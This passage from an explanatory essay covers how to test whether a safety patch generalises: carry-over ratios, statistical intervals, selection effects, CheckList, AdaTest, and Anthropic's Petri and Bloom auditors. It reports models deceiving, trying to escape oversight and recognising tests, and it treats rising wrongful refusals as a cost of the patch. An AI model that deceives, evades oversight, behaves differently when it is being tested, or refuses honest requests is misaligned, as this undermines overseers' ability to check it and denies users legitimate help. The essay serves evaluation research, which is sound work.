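The model still fails on 70 of the 200 prompts in the entailed set. A developer who tested only the direct cases would see failures fall from 120 prompts to 6 and might think the fault was fixed.

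In the prompt control, the unpatched model has the rule in its prompt and fails on only 20 prompts. So at least 50 of those 70 failures were on prompts where the model could apply the rule when given it. More varied training, or training on the text of the rule, might fix these failures. The rest may need a clearer rule or a more capable model.

Wrongful refusals rise from 4 prompts to 18. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose users make 100 requests like those in the entailed set and 1,000 honest requests like those in the outside set. The patch would then prevent about 20 deceptions and cause about 70 needless refusals. The developer might still accept this if the deceptions did much more harm than the refusals, but the carry-over ratio alone would not show the trade-off.

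With 200 prompts in each set, these figures are uncertain. If the samples before and after the patch are independent, the standard error of the 20-point fall on entailed cases is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±9.5 points, so the true fall could plausibly be from 10 to 30 points, and the carry-over ratio from roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

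Running the same prompts before and after the fix, as in the procedure, usually narrows the interval. If 44 prompts changed from failure to success and 4 changed the other way, the interval would be about ±6 points. But 200 prompts made by rewording 20 requests contain less information than 200 separate requests, so the formula would make the result look too certain.

Under the same assumption of independence, the 5-point fall on requests that need a further fact has an interval of nearly ±10 points, so the patch may have had no effect on those requests. Each sample would need about 770 prompts for the interval around an observed fall of that size to exclude zero. The 7-point rise in wrongful refusals is clearer, with an interval of about ±4 points.

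### Selection effects and missing cases

Scoring consequences only for edits that succeeded, as RippleEdits does, can mislead a tester who is comparing two methods. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, a correction to the editing method raised the number of successful edits to a model called LLaDA from 18 to 58 out of 100, but accuracy on logical generalization appeared to fall from 33% to 14%. On the nine edits that had logical generalization questions and succeeded with both methods, accuracy was 33% either way. The corrected method had also succeeded on harder edits, which lowered its average. The apparent decline could therefore come entirely from the selection of edits, though nine edits are too few to show that the methods are equally good.

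Removing questions about facts a model can't recall has a similar effect. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on recent facts, this filter kept 29% of the questions for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3, so the two models' scores came from different sets of questions. A fair comparison uses only the questions that pass the filter for both models and reports how many edits failed.

Choosing test prompts because a model failed on them can also make a fix look more effective than it is. Suppose an unpatched model has a 55% chance of failing on each of 200 prompts. If a tester runs each prompt once and keeps only the failures, the initial failure rate on the kept prompts is 100%. If the tester runs those prompts again on the same model, the rate will be about 55%, which looks like an improvement even though the model hasn't changed. The tester can avoid this error by measuring the "before" rate in a fresh run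 after choosing the prompts.

Singh found that the main tests for systems that store edits outside the weights cannot detect over-reach, and added cases that can. For half the questions, Singh removed the relevant edit from the store, so the right response was to ignore any other edit the system retrieved. On the original tests, a perfect chooser, which always took the best available action, had tied with a fixed rule that always used the stored edits. With the new cases, the perfect chooser did 4.2 points better. These cases are artificial, so they don't show how often choosing whether to apply an edit matters in practice. A safety test made up only of requests the model should refuse would also miss over-reach.

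### From checklists to automated auditors

Testing a model by sorting cases into kinds is older than current chat models. In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a method from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at its internal workings. Their method, CheckList, uses a table with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, and a column for each of three types of test:

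- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the city in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should alter the answer in a known way.

In CheckList's terms, the new wordings in the contract test are invariance tests, and the pairs that differ in one fact are directional tests. CheckList also uses templates with blanks, so a tester can produce hundreds of cases from one sentence.

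Ribeiro and colleagues argue that ordinary held-out data often share the training data's biases, which makes models look better than they are. One model was 91.3% accurate on standard data at judging whether two questions meant the same thing. But it failed every test that reversed a symmetric relation, such as matching "Is Nicole related to Heather?" with "Is Heather related to Nicole?" These tests checked logically equivalent cases three years before researchers named the reversal curse.

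In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) used a language model to write tests. Their tool, AdaTest, starts from a few examples on one topic and uses GPT-3 to generate many similar ones. It runs these on the model under test and shows a person the ones that fail worst or come closest to failing. The person keeps the valid tests, which guide the next round. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

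AdaTest also repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the failures, then searches for more. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that the first repair often overcorrected. For example, they trained a sentiment model to stop rating neutral statements about immigration as negative, but it then rated even "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Another round of tests and training corrected this.

Researchers comparing AdaTest with template-based repairs repaired up to six topics at a time and counted how many topics in the full CheckList suite each repair fixed or broke. A topic counted as broken if its failure rate rose above 20%. Template-based repairs often broke other topics, while repeated rounds of AdaTest rarely did. Standard held-out data did not show this difference. The model that compares questions scored 91.0% on those data after the template repair and 91.1% after AdaTest. On a harder set from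 another source, it scored 44.4% before any repair, 32.9% after the template repair and 53.8% after AdaTest.

Ribeiro and Lundberg point out that once a developer has trained on a set of tests, AdaTest can quickly replace them, while replacing a hand-built suite takes a lot of work. Anthropic gives a similar reason for generating safety tests automatically, which is that published tests can end up in later models' training data.

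In 2022, Anthropic used language models to write more than 150 sets of test questions. Its current tools generate whole conversations. In Petri, released in October 2025, an "auditor" model simulates a situation and talks to the model under test, while a "judge" model scores the transcript for misconduct. Petri's launch post describes a trial on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, which revealed faults including deception and attempts to escape oversight. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

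Petri explores many kinds of misconduct, whereas Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour that a researcher specifies. Bloom generates scenarios for that behaviour and estimates how often it occurs and how severe it is. Its scores correlated strongly with human labels and reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) argues that Bloom finds failures at a low rate because it doesn't adapt its search to the model under test, and adds a search that does. This should help a developer find entailed cases that a patch missed, but it makes failure rates harder to compare, because searches adapted to the unpatched and patched models will produce different cases. To calculate a carry-over ratio, the developer should test both models on the same set of cases, chosen beforehand.

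### Blind spots and test awareness

If one language model writes both the training examples and the test cases, both sets can omit the same case. For example, a model that doesn't associate computer clocks with signing dates will leave the clock request out of both. The patched model could then pass every test and still give the instructions in response to that request.

Hand-written templates can also miss cases. In CheckList's tests, a commercial model misjudged only 4% of sentences in a set that included clearly positive ones. People using AdaTest soon found that the same model rated "I really like this place" as neutral, although it got "I really liked this place" right.

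Testing can reveal a fix's blind spots even when the same generator produced both the training and test data. Ribeiro and Lundberg worked with a team that had used GPT-3 to write repair data for a model that finds tasks in emails. The team believed it had fixed the model's errors on sentences about waiting, such as "John will wait for the decision". In an hour with AdaTest, which also used GPT-3, two members found that these errors remained, along with others they had never considered. AdaTest exposed them because the model's actual failures and a person's choices guided the search.

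It also matters who thinks up the test cases. In another of Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments, people wrote political comments that they considered acceptable to post, either from their own side or while pretending to be on the other. Reviewers accepted comments from people pretending to be on their side only half as often as comments from people who really were. For the contract patch, accountants and clerks who handle signatures would probably think of cases that a language model and its developers would miss.

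Even a well-chosen set of cases can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a reinforcement learning run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. A patch could also increase test awareness by training the model to treat odd requests about dates as probable tests. The model would then fail less often on every set that looked artificial, and the carry-over ratio would be too high.

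Testers are trying to make their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to tell they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a tool on Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes two further methods. One repeatedly criticises and revises what the auditor writes. The other runs the model inside real coding-agent software, with that software's usual instructions and tools. Together they tripled a score for how often audits pass as real use, and models much less often made unprompted remarks that they might be in a test. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this doesn't prove the models had stopped noticing. A realistic test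 of the contract patch would put the unsigned contract among a company's ordinary files and give the model a week's paperwork to finish.

### Safety tests sorted by logical distance

RippleEdits gives a separate score for each type of consequence, but it covers only edits to facts. The main experiments on safety fixes compare results across formats, settings or subjects, but do not report how carry-over changes with logical distance from the fix. Logical distance differs from surface similarity, because a request can look very different from the training examples and still fall directly under the rule, or look almost identical and fall outside it.

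A lesser-known safety test may already sort its cases this way, and existing tools would make such a test easier to build. Bloom generates test scenarios from a written description of a behaviour, so a developer could write separate descriptions for direct requests, direct consequences and requests that need a further fact. People would still have to check that each scenario belonged in its set, because a scenario meant to require the fact about computer clocks might state that fact.
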